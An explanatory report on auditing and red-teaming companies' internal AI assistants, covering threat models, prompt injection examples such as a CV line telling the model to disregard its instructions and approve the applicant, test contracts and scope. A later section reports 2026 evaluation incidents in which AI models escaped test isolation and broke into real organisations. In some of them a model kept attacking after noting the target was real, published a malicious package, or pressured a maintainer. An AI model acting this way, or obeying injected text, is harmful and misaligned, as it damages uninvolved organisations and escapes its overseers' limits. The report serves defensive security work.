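# Security audits and red-team exercises on companies' internal AI systems: what they find and how the findings change threat models

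## What an internal AI system consists of and what testing it means

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment should come next. Many companies now run such models for their own staff or processes, to search contracts, summarise mail, write code or pass requests between business systems. Such a system is called an internal deployment, whether the company hosts the model itself or rents it. These systems usually have access to documents, mailboxes and business software, so anyone who gains control of one may reach those too. Companies therefore pay security staff or outside firms to attack the system before a real intruder does. The testers deliver findings, which are defects they have demonstrated and written up with cause and consequence. Besides fixing each defect, a company can use the findings to check whether its threat model was right.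 A threat model is a written account of what the company is protecting, from whom, by which routes an attack could come and on what assumptions.

### One question's path through the system

Suppose an employee in a purchasing department wants to ask the company's assistant how much notice the company must give to end its contract with a haulage firm. She first signs in, typically with the same account she uses for email. The login establishes who she is and which documents she may see. An attacker who steals her login can use the assistant and everything else she has access to.

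Her question goes to the application, the software that shows the chat window and moves text between the other parts. The application holds credentials for the document store, the model and any connected business system, which may well be worth more to a thief than any single answer. It also puts the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, before her question. A system prompt might tell the model to answer only from company documents and to leave salaries out of its replies. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, consider a leaked system prompt a minor matter if it contains only general guidance, but more serious if it contains passwords, private data or security rules that would help an attacker get round them. They advise operators to assume that outsiders can recover the prompt and to keep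 secrets out of it.

The next step is retrieval, in which the application searches the company's documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model to answer from. In an assistant bought as part of office software, the searchable material can be most of the company's working records. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* lists emails, files, chats and meetings, as well as the web and anything the user attaches. Tampering with this material is a less obvious risk than theft but can be worse, because someone who adds one document to the store may influence the answer given to everyone who asks about that subject.

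The model receives all of this as one long text and writes a reply. Its weights, the numbers set during training, are worth stealing if the company trained it on private records, because models can memorise rare strings and repeat them. If the company uses a stock model that anyone can download, there is little to steal, but an altered copy could still do damage.

Some models can also use tools, which are functions for sending mail, running code or changing records. A model that acts through tools is an agent. In the purchasing example, a tool might look up the contract's end date in the finance system or send the notice to the haulage firm. An attacker wants to use the tool's authority. Some agents also keep a memory between sessions, and a false entry in it can distort answers for weeks.

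The reply returns through the application, often after further checks. Microsoft says that in Copilot these include security, compliance and privacy reviews. The system then writes a log. If the log contains full questions and answers, it is a second store of the company's secrets, and an intruder may want to read it or erase the record of the intrusion. Natanzi and Tang recommend that companies record, besides the conversation, which documents the system retrieved, what it passed to each tool, which actions a person approved and which version of the model was running. Without those records, an investigator may see that an answer was wrong but be unable to trace the document behind it.

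A defence at one point on this path does little to protect the others. Natanzi and Tang point out that preventing a model from memorising its training data does not help if retrieval returns documents to people who should not see them, and that strict document permissions do not protect a password that someone pasted into the system prompt.

### Which parts the company can inspect

How much of the path a company can examine depends on how it acquired the system. The *AI Security Scoping Matrix* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sorts uses of generative AI into five steps by how much of the model and its data the company owns. In slides for AWS, Ryland (2024) lists the steps, from least to greatest ownership, as public consumer applications, business software with AI features, the company's own applications on a ready-made model, models it has adjusted with its own data, and models it has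 trained from scratch. Ownership is a reasonable basis for dividing responsibility, but access matters more to a tester. Access differs mainly between a self-hosted model on the company's own machines, a model rented from a provider and reached over the network, and a finished assistant inside office software.

| Part | Self-hosted model | Rented model | Bought assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and their permissions | Open to inspection | Open to inspection | Open to inspection |
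| Application code and system prompt | Open | Open | Settings only |
| Model | File and behaviour | Behaviour only | Behaviour only, through the supplier's application |
| Tools | Open | Open | Connections and permissions the company has set |
| Logs | Complete, if the company keeps them | The company's side | Whatever the supplier makes available |

The table slightly overstates the advantage of self-hosting. A company that holds the model file still cannot read it the way a programmer reads code. Natanzi and Tang describe model files as large, opaque and hard to inspect. An attacker can change a model's behaviour with an adapter, a small add-on file, without altering the main weights. The package that delivers a model can also contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. Holding the file mostly lets a company check where it came from and run it in isolation.

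At the other end, a company that buys an assistant controls its own data, while the provider controls the application and the model, according to AWS. Microsoft states that Copilot reaches only data that the individual user is authorised to see. The customer cannot read the code that enforces this, but it can test the behaviour using accounts with different levels of access and check whether its own permissions are sensible.

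### How text becomes a command

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* explains prompt injection to security professionals with the example of a recruiter's system that instructs a model to score whether each candidate's CV meets the firm's requirements. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the application, and the model approves it. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the article, which the centre published in December 2025.

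Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. A line that a candidate puts in a CV is an indirect injection, because the model reads it as part of the content and the candidate never touches the recruiter's system. If a recruiter typed the same line into the chat window to help a friend, the injection would be direct. Jailbreaking usually means getting a model to break its safety rules. It overlaps with prompt injection, but the line in the CV is an injection even though it breaks no safety rule.

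Older software has had a similar problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for a name or an address, and the database carries them out. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part of a request is the command and which is data, so that nothing typed into the field can become a command. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, describes the same pattern in the telephone network, which once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so that a caller could operate the switch by whistling the right tone. This stopped working when engineers moved the signals to a separate channel in the 1980s.

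Nobody has yet found such a separate channel for a language model. The system prompt, CV and question all reach the model as one sequence, and it processes every part in the same way, to predict what comes next. Developers can make an attack harder by putting markers around the CV, training the model to give the operator's instructions priority, or adding a detector for suspicious text. David C objects that these measures impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has no such distinction internally, and he thinks it "very possible" that no one will ever fully prevent prompt injection. This is an argument from how models work, not a proof. Natanzi and Tang similarly conclude that delimiters and system prompts help but do not guarantee separation.

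David C prefers to treat the model as a confusable deputy. In security, a confused deputy is a privileged component that someone without those privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. On this view, the damage an injection can do depends on the model's permissions. If the model can only write a summary, the worst result is a bad summary, but if it has tools, the worst case is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to them. He also worries about timing. SQL injection dates from the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, by which time many unprotected websites relied on databases. Companies are now building language models into most of their applications at a similar stage of understanding.

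### The parts of a threat model

NIST, the US standards agency, describes threat modeling in its glossary as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and the defence of a system. In practice, threat modeling produces a document, and most of its parts appear in Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*.

**Assets** are the things of value, including contracts and credentials as well as less tangible things such as customer trust and the system's availability.

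**Adversaries** are the people who might attack, described by what they can already reach. Natanzi and Tang distinguish seven types. In the purchasing example, these would include an employee who types prompts, an administrator with access to logs and settings, and someone who tampers with a model file before the company downloads it. The haulage firm would also count because it sends invoices that the assistant may later retrieve, even though it has no account on the system.

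**Entry points** are the places where an adversary's text or requests get in, such as the chat window, a shared folder or an inbox.

A **trust boundary** is a point where data or requests pass between parts of the system that are trusted to different degrees. Microsoft advises that data crossing one may need to be checked or blocked.

**Controls** are the measures that prevent an attack, limit its damage or bring it to someone's attention.

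**Assumptions** are things the company believes to be true but hasn't tested. Microsoft's examples include the assumptions that open-source components contain no malicious code and that "all authenticated users have benign intent".

A well-written threat combines several of these and specifies who acts, what must already be true, what the attacker does and what happens to the company as a result. For example, a haulage firm puts an instruction in one of its invoices, which the assistant can retrieve. The assistant then reports a longer notice period than the contract contains, and the company pays for months it did not owe. A tester can try out this scenario, but has much less to work with when the threat is described only as "risk of prompt injection".

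Language models complicate the trust boundaries in a threat model more than any other part of it. An architect can separate the company's instructions from a supplier's invoice on a diagram, but the prompt combines them in continuous text with no boundary between them. A company that wrote its threat model for an ordinary document search may have correctly assumed that only its staff could give the system instructions, but that assumption no longer holds once the assistant reads mail from outside the company.

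### What each kind of test can settle

A company commissions an audit to find out whether its system meets stated criteria. NIST's *audit* entry defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering evidence and judging how far the criteria are met. An auditor of the purchasing assistant would compare its design, code, settings and records with, say, the company's policy on access to contracts, and could report a breach of that policy even if nobody had exploited it. The criteria limit what the auditor examines, so if none of them mentions suppliers' invoices, the auditor has little reason to check those.

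In a penetration test, testers look for as many defects that an attacker could exploit as they can find within an agreed scope and a fixed time. According to one definition in NIST's *penetration testing* entry, most such tests involve looking for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any one alone. These combinations matter in a system with this many parts, where a folder permission and a mail tool that each look harmless can together let data leave the company.

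In a red-team exercise, attackers pursue a set goal, such as stealing the haulage contract, and the exercise also tests how the defenders react. NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes a simulated attack on an organisation's missions or business processes under real-world conditions. According to the federal control text that ATO Pathways reprints, the exercise goes further than penetration testing by examining whether the organisation can mount an effective defence, and it may include deception by telephone or in person. 7ASecurity's *How to Choose Between AI Red Teaming and an AI Security Assessment* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI systems, though the firm has a commercial interest because it sells such tests. A red team that reaches its goal by one route can leave many others unexplored, so the exercise is a poor way to compile a list of defects. Which test a company should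 buy depends largely on how much it has already fixed.

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks with a scoring rule. It is useful for comparing two models, or two versions of one model, on known attacks. A high score does not establish that a system is secure. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* explains that developers can patch a model against the published prompts or include them in its training. A low score is more informative because it shows that weaknesses exist.

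The AI industry uses "red teaming" far more loosely than NIST does. NVIDIA's definition covers any systematic testing of models, and of systems that contain them, for vulnerabilities and risky behaviour, and it does not require anyone to observe how defenders respond. Much of this work is penetration testing under NIST's stricter usage. NVIDIA also separates security red teaming, which covers issues such as confidentiality, from content red teaming, which involves trying to get a model to produce offensive or otherwise unwanted text. A company that buys only content red teaming might get a long report on rude replies that does not cover whether the assistant discloses contracts to the wrong people.

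NVIDIA's account draws on a study in which researchers interviewed dozens of practitioners and found their work to be largely manual and exploratory. The standard of proof suits this kind of work: "if we get a failure just one time, then the failure is possible". One successful attack is enough to establish that a defect exists, but not to estimate how often the attack would work.

### Where the practice came from

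Appointing someone to take the other side is an old practice. The Catholic Church originally used a devil's advocate to develop objections to proposed saints, according to a red-teaming glossary from the University at Albany (2019). The "red" in "red team" comes from Cold War gaming, in which American planners had a team play the Soviet side. Computer security later adopted both the method and the name. In 1997, during a US Defense Department exercise called Eligible Receiver, a National Security Agency team broke into the department's own networks.

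Microsoft formed a red team for AI in 2018, about four years before ChatGPT was released. At first the team mostly tested classifiers, which are programs that sort images or messages into categories. A typical attack altered an input slightly so that the program put it in the wrong category. NVIDIA also built a team, made up of offensive security specialists and data scientists, and said that organisations were using red teams to explore the immediate risks until standards and mature testing arrived.

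Researchers named prompt injection in 2022. NVIDIA dates the red teaming of language models to 2023, which seems about right for industry practice, though people were attacking models with text before then. Written methods came later. OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes guidance on software security, announced its first guide to red teaming generative AI in January 2025 and presented it as a structured, risk-based method (OWASP, 2025). In October 2026 it published the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, which divides the work into eight phases from planning to remediation and covers agents as well as models and applications.

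## Choosing the kind of test, the testers and the rules

A company that has never tested its purchasing assistant will learn little from a red-team exercise. The attackers need only one way in, and on an untested system they will probably find an easy one, such as a contracts folder that all staff can open. The company will have paid for weeks of work to find a problem that an auditor could have found by checking the folder's permissions.

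### Which test to buy first

7ASecurity advises companies to choose the kind of test by their operational maturity, using a penetration test to build a secure baseline. This is sensible, but many companies are at an earlier stage. If nobody can list the documents, mailboxes and tools the assistant can reach, an audit should come first, because testers cannot agree a scope for a system that nobody has described. An audit can also reveal that the company keeps no useful logs, which testers looking for a way in might never notice. However, audits are much worse than testing at finding combinations of weaknesses.

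*Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) covers weakness and vulnerability assessment as well as penetration testing and red teaming. Such an assessment usually lists weaknesses without exploiting them. It is a cheap first step, though some of the weaknesses will turn out not to matter.

The right kind of test depends on the maturity of the system as much as on that of the company. A bank may have a security team on duty all night and an AI assistant that it launched last month. The bank is ready for a red-team exercise on its payment network, but the assistant still needs a penetration test, and may need another when it gains a tool for sending email.

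Some companies are legally required to run certain tests. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Most of them must test systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year. Supervisors also select some firms for threat-led penetration testing, in effect a red-team exercise on live systems, normally every three years. These rules cover an internal assistant if a critical function depends on it. New York's financial regulator also requires most of the firms it supervises to run a penetration test every year. The EU's AI Act has required adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine their developers dates from 2 August 2026. This duty falls on the developer, not on a company that only rents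 a model. The Act also requires testing of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind, so an employer should check which date is in force.

### In-house staff or an outside firm

An in-house team knows where the valuable documents are and can test again after every change. But it often shares the designers' assumptions, so if both groups have overlooked suppliers' invoices, nobody will test them. Staff may also be reluctant to write a harsh report about a project their own director sponsors.

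An outside firm has seen other companies' mistakes and has less to lose by being blunt. But it may spend much of a two-week engagement learning how the business works, and could miss that a wrong notice period in a contract costs more than a leaked phone list. A firm's quality is hard to judge before hiring it, but OWASP publishes criteria for evaluating red-teaming providers and their tools, and a buyer can ask for an anonymized sample report to see whether the firm tests more than the model's replies.

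The two arrangements work well in sequence. An outside firm can look for what the company has overlooked, and the in-house team can then repeat the successful attacks whenever the system changes.

### People or programs

Automated testing includes scanners, which run a fixed set of checks, and autonomous agents, which choose each attack based on the result of the last one, as a person would. In 2026, the security firm CodeWall used such an agent against Lilli, McKinsey's internal assistant.

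Buyers are wary of fully autonomous testing. In a 2026 survey by Cobalt, which sells penetration testing by human specialists, 9% of respondents were open to it, and 78% reported that automated scanners had missed critical problems. Both results suit Cobalt's business. The second is about scanners, so it is poor evidence of what agents can do.

Mulla and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable view of automation in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They analysed logs of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges from Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems. Automated approaches had a success rate of 69.5%, against 47.6% for manual ones. On challenges that called for creative reasoning, however, people who succeeded by hand were often about five times faster.

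There are several reasons to be cautious about the gap of 22 percentage points. Only 5.2% of users, about 87 people, automated their attacks. They chose to do so, and people able to write an attack program may have been better attackers to begin with. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the company that runs Crucible and sells tools for this kind of testing. The challenges are also unusually well suited to automation, because each has a definite solution and a program can check at once whether it has succeeded. In a real company, someone has to judge whether an attack succeeded, for example by deciding whether an assistant's remark about a supplier's finances was confidential.

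The study therefore supports using programs for high-volume testing, such as running hundreds of variations on one attack against each new version of the model. It does not show that programs can choose the right target or judge how much a successful attack would harm the company. A company can reasonably pay people to do those two things and let them automate the rest. If a firm offers only an autonomous agent, the buyer should ask who reads the agent's results before they go into the report.

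### What the testers may see and touch

Testers who have the source code, system prompt and settings can spend their time looking for defects instead of guessing how the system works. They are also more likely to find the root cause of a finding, such as a design choice or false assumption that may produce others. However, they cannot easily show how hard the attack would be for someone without that knowledge. Testers who start without it can show this, but their failures are difficult to interpret. If they find no way into the contract store in ten days, it may be secure, or an attacker with a month might succeed.

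Starting a test of an internal deployment with no access is often a waste of money, because many likely adversaries already have some. Testers should at least receive an ordinary employee's account and a second one with different rights, so that they can check whether one user can obtain the other's documents. They should also be able to send in material without an account, as a supplier would by email or invoice. The vendor's terms may restrict testing of a rented model or a bought assistant.

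The next decision is where to test. A staging copy is a separate installation where developers try out changes. Testers can delete records there and send mail to invented addresses without hurting anyone. But staging copies tend to have fewer documents and cleaner permissions than the live system, which can distort results in either direction. A planted invoice will come up in retrieval far more often among fifty documents than among half a million, so the attack will look easier than it is. An old folder that somebody accidentally opened to the whole company will probably be missing from the copy, so the test would not find it.

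A red-team exercise makes little sense outside production, the live system that staff use, because that is where the real permissions and defenders are. The danger of testing there is that a planted document could lead the assistant to give a wrong answer to a buyer who acts on it. Testers can reduce this risk by developing the attack in staging and then confirming it in production with a harmless marker, such as a nonsense word that the planted document tells the assistant to include in its reply.

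The choice of test data raises a similar problem. With synthetic (invented) records, nothing confidential can leak during the test, but the records won't include the password that someone pasted into meeting notes three years ago, which is the kind of thing an attacker hopes to find. Real data contains such accidents, but they then end up in the testers' notes and screenshots. If the testers use a rented model to generate attacks or sort results, the data may also go to the model's provider. A good compromise is to keep the real folders and permissions and place a few marked, invented records among them. The testers try to retrieve those records and never need to open the rest.

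### The eight phases of an engagement

OWASP's manual divides these decisions and the work that follows into eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, described each phase in the draft that OWASP opened for comment in July. The October version keeps the same order. The phases apply to the purchasing assistant as follows.

1. Planning and scoping: the company and the testers agree on objectives, the skills the team needs and the rules of engagement. They might decide that the main objective is to change what the assistant tells staff about a contract.
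2. Reconnaissance: the testers gather information about the system's design, behaviour and defences. They may be able to infer which family of model it uses from the way it refuses unsafe requests.
3. Attack surface mapping: they chart every point where someone can reach or influence the system, along with its trust boundaries, data flows and safeguards. They then compare this map with published lists of known threats to make a test plan. Suppliers' invoices should appear on the map here, if nobody has thought of them before.
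4. Exploitation: the testers carry out attacks, including prompt injection, jailbreaks, the poisoning of document stores and attempts to copy the model. The manual groups these by the kind of harm they aim at.
5. Persistence and escalation: they see whether an attack survives the end of a chat, for instance through a false entry in the assistant's memory, and whether they can push the system into actions it should not take.
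6. Impact assessment: they establish what data the attack exposed, how far the damage could spread and how serious it is on a consistent scale.
7. Evaluation and reporting: they score the results in a way that others can reproduce, and write them up separately for executives, engineers and compliance staff.
8. Remediation: they pair each confirmed attack with a means of detecting it. The company turns successful attacks into regression tests, stored tests that repeat an old attack after each change to see whether the defect has returned.

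The seventh phase uses several measures that a buyer will see in reports. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve their goal under stated conditions. Recall is the share of real attacks that a detector catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, this is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack that works 2% of the time therefore has about an 87% chance of working at least once in a hundred attempts. To judge the risk from a 2% success rate, a buyer also needs to know how many attempts an attacker could make.

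The phases will be less orderly in practice, because an attack in phase four often uncovers a connection that the map missed. The order still helps when a budget is tight, because a company that pays only for exploitation is likely to get the attacks its testers already know, whether or not they suit the system. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a separate guide, also puts understanding the system and identifying threats before writing attack scenarios.

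### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, described some uses of red teaming as security theatre, meaning protection that looks reassuring but does little. They reviewed published exercises and research, and found that the practice varied widely in its purpose, what people tested, who did the testing, what resources they had, and which decisions followed. The stated purpose was often vague. They accepted that companies might be using red teaming effectively in private, but criticised the habit of presenting it as an answer to every risk.

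CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from a think tank at Georgetown University, disputes the idea that red teaming consists mainly of typing prompts. Attendees at DEF CON, a hacker convention, attacked language models this way, but some experts consider such work closer to stress testing than to red teaming as computer security used the term. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) later argued more broadly in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that testers concentrate on flaws in individual models and overlook what happens when models, users and surroundings interact.

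Practitioners can reply that the better engagements now attack whole systems and end in repairs, as OWASP's manual recommends. If a tester shows that a supplier's invoice changes the assistant's answer, and the company fixes the cause and retests, the assistant is more secure than it was.

The reply fails when the company has set the scope to avoid the part it worries about, even if the testers follow a manual. Before signing, it helps to ask which decision the result could change. The exercise is mostly for show if the assistant will go live next month whatever the testers find.

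### What to put in the contract and the report

The contract should settle at least these points:

- the goal of the test and the decision that depends on it
- the systems, accounts, data and suppliers in scope, and the ones that are off limits
- written permission from the owner of each system
- forbidden methods, which might include deceiving staff or deleting records
- dates and hours, and who can stop the test at any moment
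- where the testers may store data, which outside models they may send it to and when they must delete it
- a complete, time-stamped record of the testers' actions, including the ones that failed
- how quickly they must report an urgent finding, and who may publish what
- time for testing again after repairs

The final report should state which versions of the model, system prompt and settings the testers used, and what they did not test. For each finding, it should give the attacker's starting access, steps that the company's engineers can repeat, the number of attempts and successes, the consequence and the probable root cause. It should also include failed attacks, since they are the only evidence that a control worked, and any times at which defenders noticed something. The most useful page for whoever maintains the threat model is often a short list of the assumptions that turned out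 to be false.

### Permission, and the Cathedral dispute

Breaking into a computer system without permission is a crime in many countries, so testers need authorisation before they start. A dispute in October 2026 showed that a general permission can leave a lot unsettled.

Cathedral, a security start-up founded months earlier by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had reached Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the test took place under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, a standing arrangement for outside researchers to test the company's systems and report what they find. The agents got in through third-party software for administration, sales, HR and IT, and did not need to attack Anthropic's Claude model. Cathedral's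 draft report says the material they reached included employees' pay, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, but said Cathedral never reached customer conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of overstating the implications for national security and failing to disclose all its testing. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good research practice.

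The two sides also give different impressions of how long the work took. Anthropic told the Washington Post that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it gave up and turned to a supplier's (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Both accounts could be true if Cathedral started counting its 12 hours after the failed attempts. Cathedral has raised $160 million and works for at least three federal agencies, so a fast break-in at a famous company is good publicity, while Anthropic has an interest in calling the damage limited. Chowdhary notes that neither account has been independently confirmed.

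The contract can require a complete log of the testing, which would resolve the questions about timing and disclosure. It should also limit how much data testers may open to prove that they have access, which avoids disputes about what "minimum" means. One marked record is usually enough. A company can let testers use its own account on a supplier's software, but it normally has no right to authorise an attack on the supplier's servers, so it must ask the supplier first.

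### Keeping the test inside its limits

A human tester who goes outside the agreed scope can usually recognise the mistake. In 2026 several AI companies found that models had carried on into other people's systems during tests of their hacking ability. These were not tests of office assistants, but a company that uses an autonomous agent for testing takes on much the same risk.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. The models then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Testers should therefore assume that the isolation may fail. The test machines should hold no credentials that are valid elsewhere, and someone should monitor outgoing traffic and be able to cut it off.

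The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations. Each model was working on a capture-the-flag challenge, an exercise in which the attacker must retrieve hidden information from another machine. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

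In the first case, the invented target company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, found the real company, extracted credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of production data. This happened in four runs. In all four, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued. Test designers can avoid this accident by using the domain endings that internet standards reserve for testing, which can never belong to a real company.

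The second case harmed an organisation that the model had not targeted. Claude Mythos 5 found fictional setup instructions naming a software package that did not exist, so it published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. A test that needs a package registry should therefore have a private copy, with no route to the public one.

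In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application with well-known techniques. It stopped when it identified the target as unrelated to the exercise. An alarm on the number of outgoing connections would probably have caught this much sooner. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic found the incidents only in late July. The two organisations it had managed to contact by then had noticed nothing, so testers cannot rely on complaints to find out that they have gone outside the exercise.

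Anthropic concluded that it and Irregular should have checked every internet route before the tests, watched the logs during them and reviewed the records more thoroughly. Each party to a contract can easily assume that the other has done this, so the contract should name the person who checks the network and require proof of the check before the first attack. Anthropic had also run the models without the safeguards it applies to public versions, to measure their full ability. A buyer should ask whether a vendor's testing agent also runs without such safeguards.

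There is less agreement about how much the models were to blame. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making models behave as intended). By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them, along with a British case, to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

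The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. In the institute's later replays, reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack. This casts doubt on Anthropic's suggestion, made after its own incidents, that a clearer statement of scope in the prompt would probably have kept its models off the internet. A written scope is still worth giving to an agent, but network controls have to enforce it.

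The problem also arises outside hacking exercises. Moon (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, reports that Anthropic's agents had meddled with government sites during testing. In response, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A company testing an assistant that can browse the web or send mail can apply the same rule by blocking every outside address at the start and opening only those the test needs.

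## Writing the first threat model

Testers can map a system themselves, but they need a written threat model to learn what its owners assume about it and attack those assumptions. If a company assumes that only its employees can put text in front of the model, and nobody records this, the testers may never think of trying a letter from a customer. *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures*, by Brauchler of the security firm NCC Group, traces most serious defects to mistaken beliefs about how a model interacts with the ordinary software around it. NCC Group has attacked dozens of AI applications, but it sells this kind of testing and Brauchler gives no counts, so his claim is an experienced tester's impression.

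### An invented insurer

The insurer in the following example is invented. It has 3,000 employees, and its assistant, which uses a rented model, helps them handle claims. The assistant has four connections to the insurer's other systems:

- retrieval over 200,000 documents, including policy wordings, claims files, medical reports and personnel records
- a mailbox connector, which reads the user's mail and can send replies
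- a ticketing tool, which opens and changes tickets for claims and IT requests
- a script runner, which runs short programs that the model writes, mostly for calculations on spreadsheets

The project team starts with a data-flow diagram, in which boxes represent components, arrows show how data moves and dashed lines mark trust boundaries. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to draw the system as it really operates, since design documents tend to simplify it. It also treats the code that assembles the prompt as a security boundary, because teams make assumptions there, often without noticing, about which text they can trust. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* also recommends mapping tool permissions and the points where a person must approve an action. The insurer's diagram needs arrows in both directions between the assistant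 and the ticketing system, since a ticket the assistant writes may later become part of its input.

The team then has to mark who can write to each input. Brauchler (2025), in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, recommends a table of sources, the systems that supply a model's input, against sinks, which are whatever uses its output. The aim is to find an adversary who can write to a source that leads to a sink they want to reach. For the insurer, the sources are the harder half:

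| Input | Who puts it there | Whose words it may contain |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developers | Developers |
| Question in the chat window | Employees | Employees, and anyone whose text they paste in |
| Documents | Employees | Claimants, doctors, repairers, lawyers |
| Mail | Anyone who has the address | Anyone |
| Tickets | Employees, and customers through a web form | Employees and customers |
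| Results from scripts | The script runner | Whoever wrote the data that the script processed |

The sinks are the employee's screen, outgoing mail, tickets and the script runner. The application puts all the inputs into one prompt, so any input could influence any sink. For example, a claimant's letter could in principle affect an outgoing email.

The insurer's team noted that the assistant opens a message or document only when an employee asks about something, and wrongly concluded that everything the model reads comes from employees. An employee's question affects which text the assistant opens, but someone else may have written that text.

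### What to protect, and from whom

The insurer's obvious assets are its medical reports, customers' bank details and the credentials that the application holds. Microsoft warns that teams often neglect abstract assets such as the correctness of answers, although failures in these do the most lasting damage. It also suggests deciding early which actions the system must never take. The insurer might decide that the assistant must never approve a payment or send a medical report outside the company. Testers can then try to make the assistant break these rules, and any breach counts as a finding.

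The adversaries include a claimant who wants a larger payout, an employee curious about a colleague's salary, and criminals who want medical records to sell or use for extortion. It helps to record how much effort each could make. *AI Threats*, a No Starch Press book chapter on attacks against AI systems, summarises a five-tier scale that the research organisation RAND published in 2024. The lowest tier is one person with some professional skill, a few days and up to $1,000. The second is a capable hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000. The third covers criminal syndicates and insiders, with the equivalent of ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million. The top two tiers are state operations, with budgets of up to $10 million and $1 billion.

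The insurer could reasonably plan for the first three tiers and record that it has not planned for the others. RAND designed the scale for theft of model weights, which this insurer does not hold, but the estimates of attackers' resources are still useful. RAND's budget figures may understate what attackers in the lowest tiers can do because, according to No Starch Press, criminals already rent out AI tools for phishing and for faking voices or video for as little as $400 a month.

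### Microsoft's scheme, and users who mean no harm

Microsoft's AI red team uses a fixed scheme to describe attacks, which Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, set out alongside the lessons from the team's work. It has five parts:

- **System:** the model or complete application under test.
- **Actor:** the person whom the testers imitate.
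- **Tactics, techniques and procedures:** the stages of the attack, the method at each stage, and the steps needed to reproduce it.
- **Weakness:** the defect that makes the attack possible.
- **Impact:** what happens as a result.

One example is an assistant that summarises email. A scammer (the actor) sends an email with a hidden instruction telling the assistant to show the reader a malicious link. The technique is indirect prompt injection, and the weakness is that the model fails to separate instructions from data. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware.

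Impact comes last in the scheme, but Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting there and working backwards to the routes an adversary could take. This makes a test more likely to find real risks. To identify the impacts, they consider what the system can do and where people use it, since the same model poses far more risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps with fiction. The system's capabilities can also rule out some tests. For example, a small model may be unable to read instructions in an unusual encoding, so testing it with them would probably waste money.

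The actor can be an ordinary user with no bad intent. Suppose a claims handler at the insurer asks the AI system who is working on a case, and the reply quotes a colleague's sick note from the personnel files. The defect and the breach of privacy are the same as if the handler had been snooping. A team that considers only attackers will tend to test only the questions attackers would ask.

Some accidents involve no security defect. A claims handler asks whether a policy covers flood damage, the assistant answers from last year's wording, and the insurer refuses a valid claim. Microsoft lists three common patterns: users overestimate what the system knows, use its output for purposes it was not designed for, or accept wrong answers because the design makes errors hard to spot. The insurer's team left the flood case out of its first threat model because it considered wrong answers a quality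 issue. Many security teams would do the same, but then nobody will test for the problem unless another department does.

The scheme describes attacks that testers have already carried out. Before testing, a company doesn't know whether a given weakness exists, so in place of the weakness the team can write an assumption that would rule it out, such as "retrieval respects document permissions". If a test disproves that assumption, the weakness is that retrieval ignores document permissions.

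### The model as a possible attacker

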